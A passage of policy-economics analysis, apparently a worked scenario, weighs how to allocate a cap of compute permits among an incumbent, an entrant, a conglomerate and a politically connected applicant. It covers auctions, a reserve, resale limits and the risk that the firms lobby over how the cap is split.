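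The open auction keeps political connections from deciding who gets most of the compute, since the connected applicant wins none of the 90 permits. However, all of them go to rich firms. A holding limit of 60 permits that also applied to resale would stop the incumbent from buying the entrant's 15 permits.

The reserve protects the entrant from richer bidders only if resale is restricted. If holders could sell to anyone, bids from the connected applicant would push the price of reserved permits to nearly $60 million, and the entrant could afford only nine, fewer than in a full auction. The authority should let holders sell reserved permits only to other eligible firms. The connected applicant would still get five permits for weak uses, at a profit of just $10 million.

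Public assignment helps users whose work is valuable but earns no money, though it leaves room for favouritism. At the auction price, the ten assigned permits are worth $650 million, enough to attract lobbyists. Assigning only a twelfth of the cap this way limits the damage, and banning resale stops a favoured recipient from turning its permits into cash.

Firms would also lobby over the size of each part. If the authority moved the ten public permits into the open auction, the price would drop to $60 million, and annual profits would rise by $285 million for the incumbent and $185 million for the conglomerate. A government that wants to keep a public share would have to set it in law for much longer than the permits last, or the two firms could lobby to change it before every auction.
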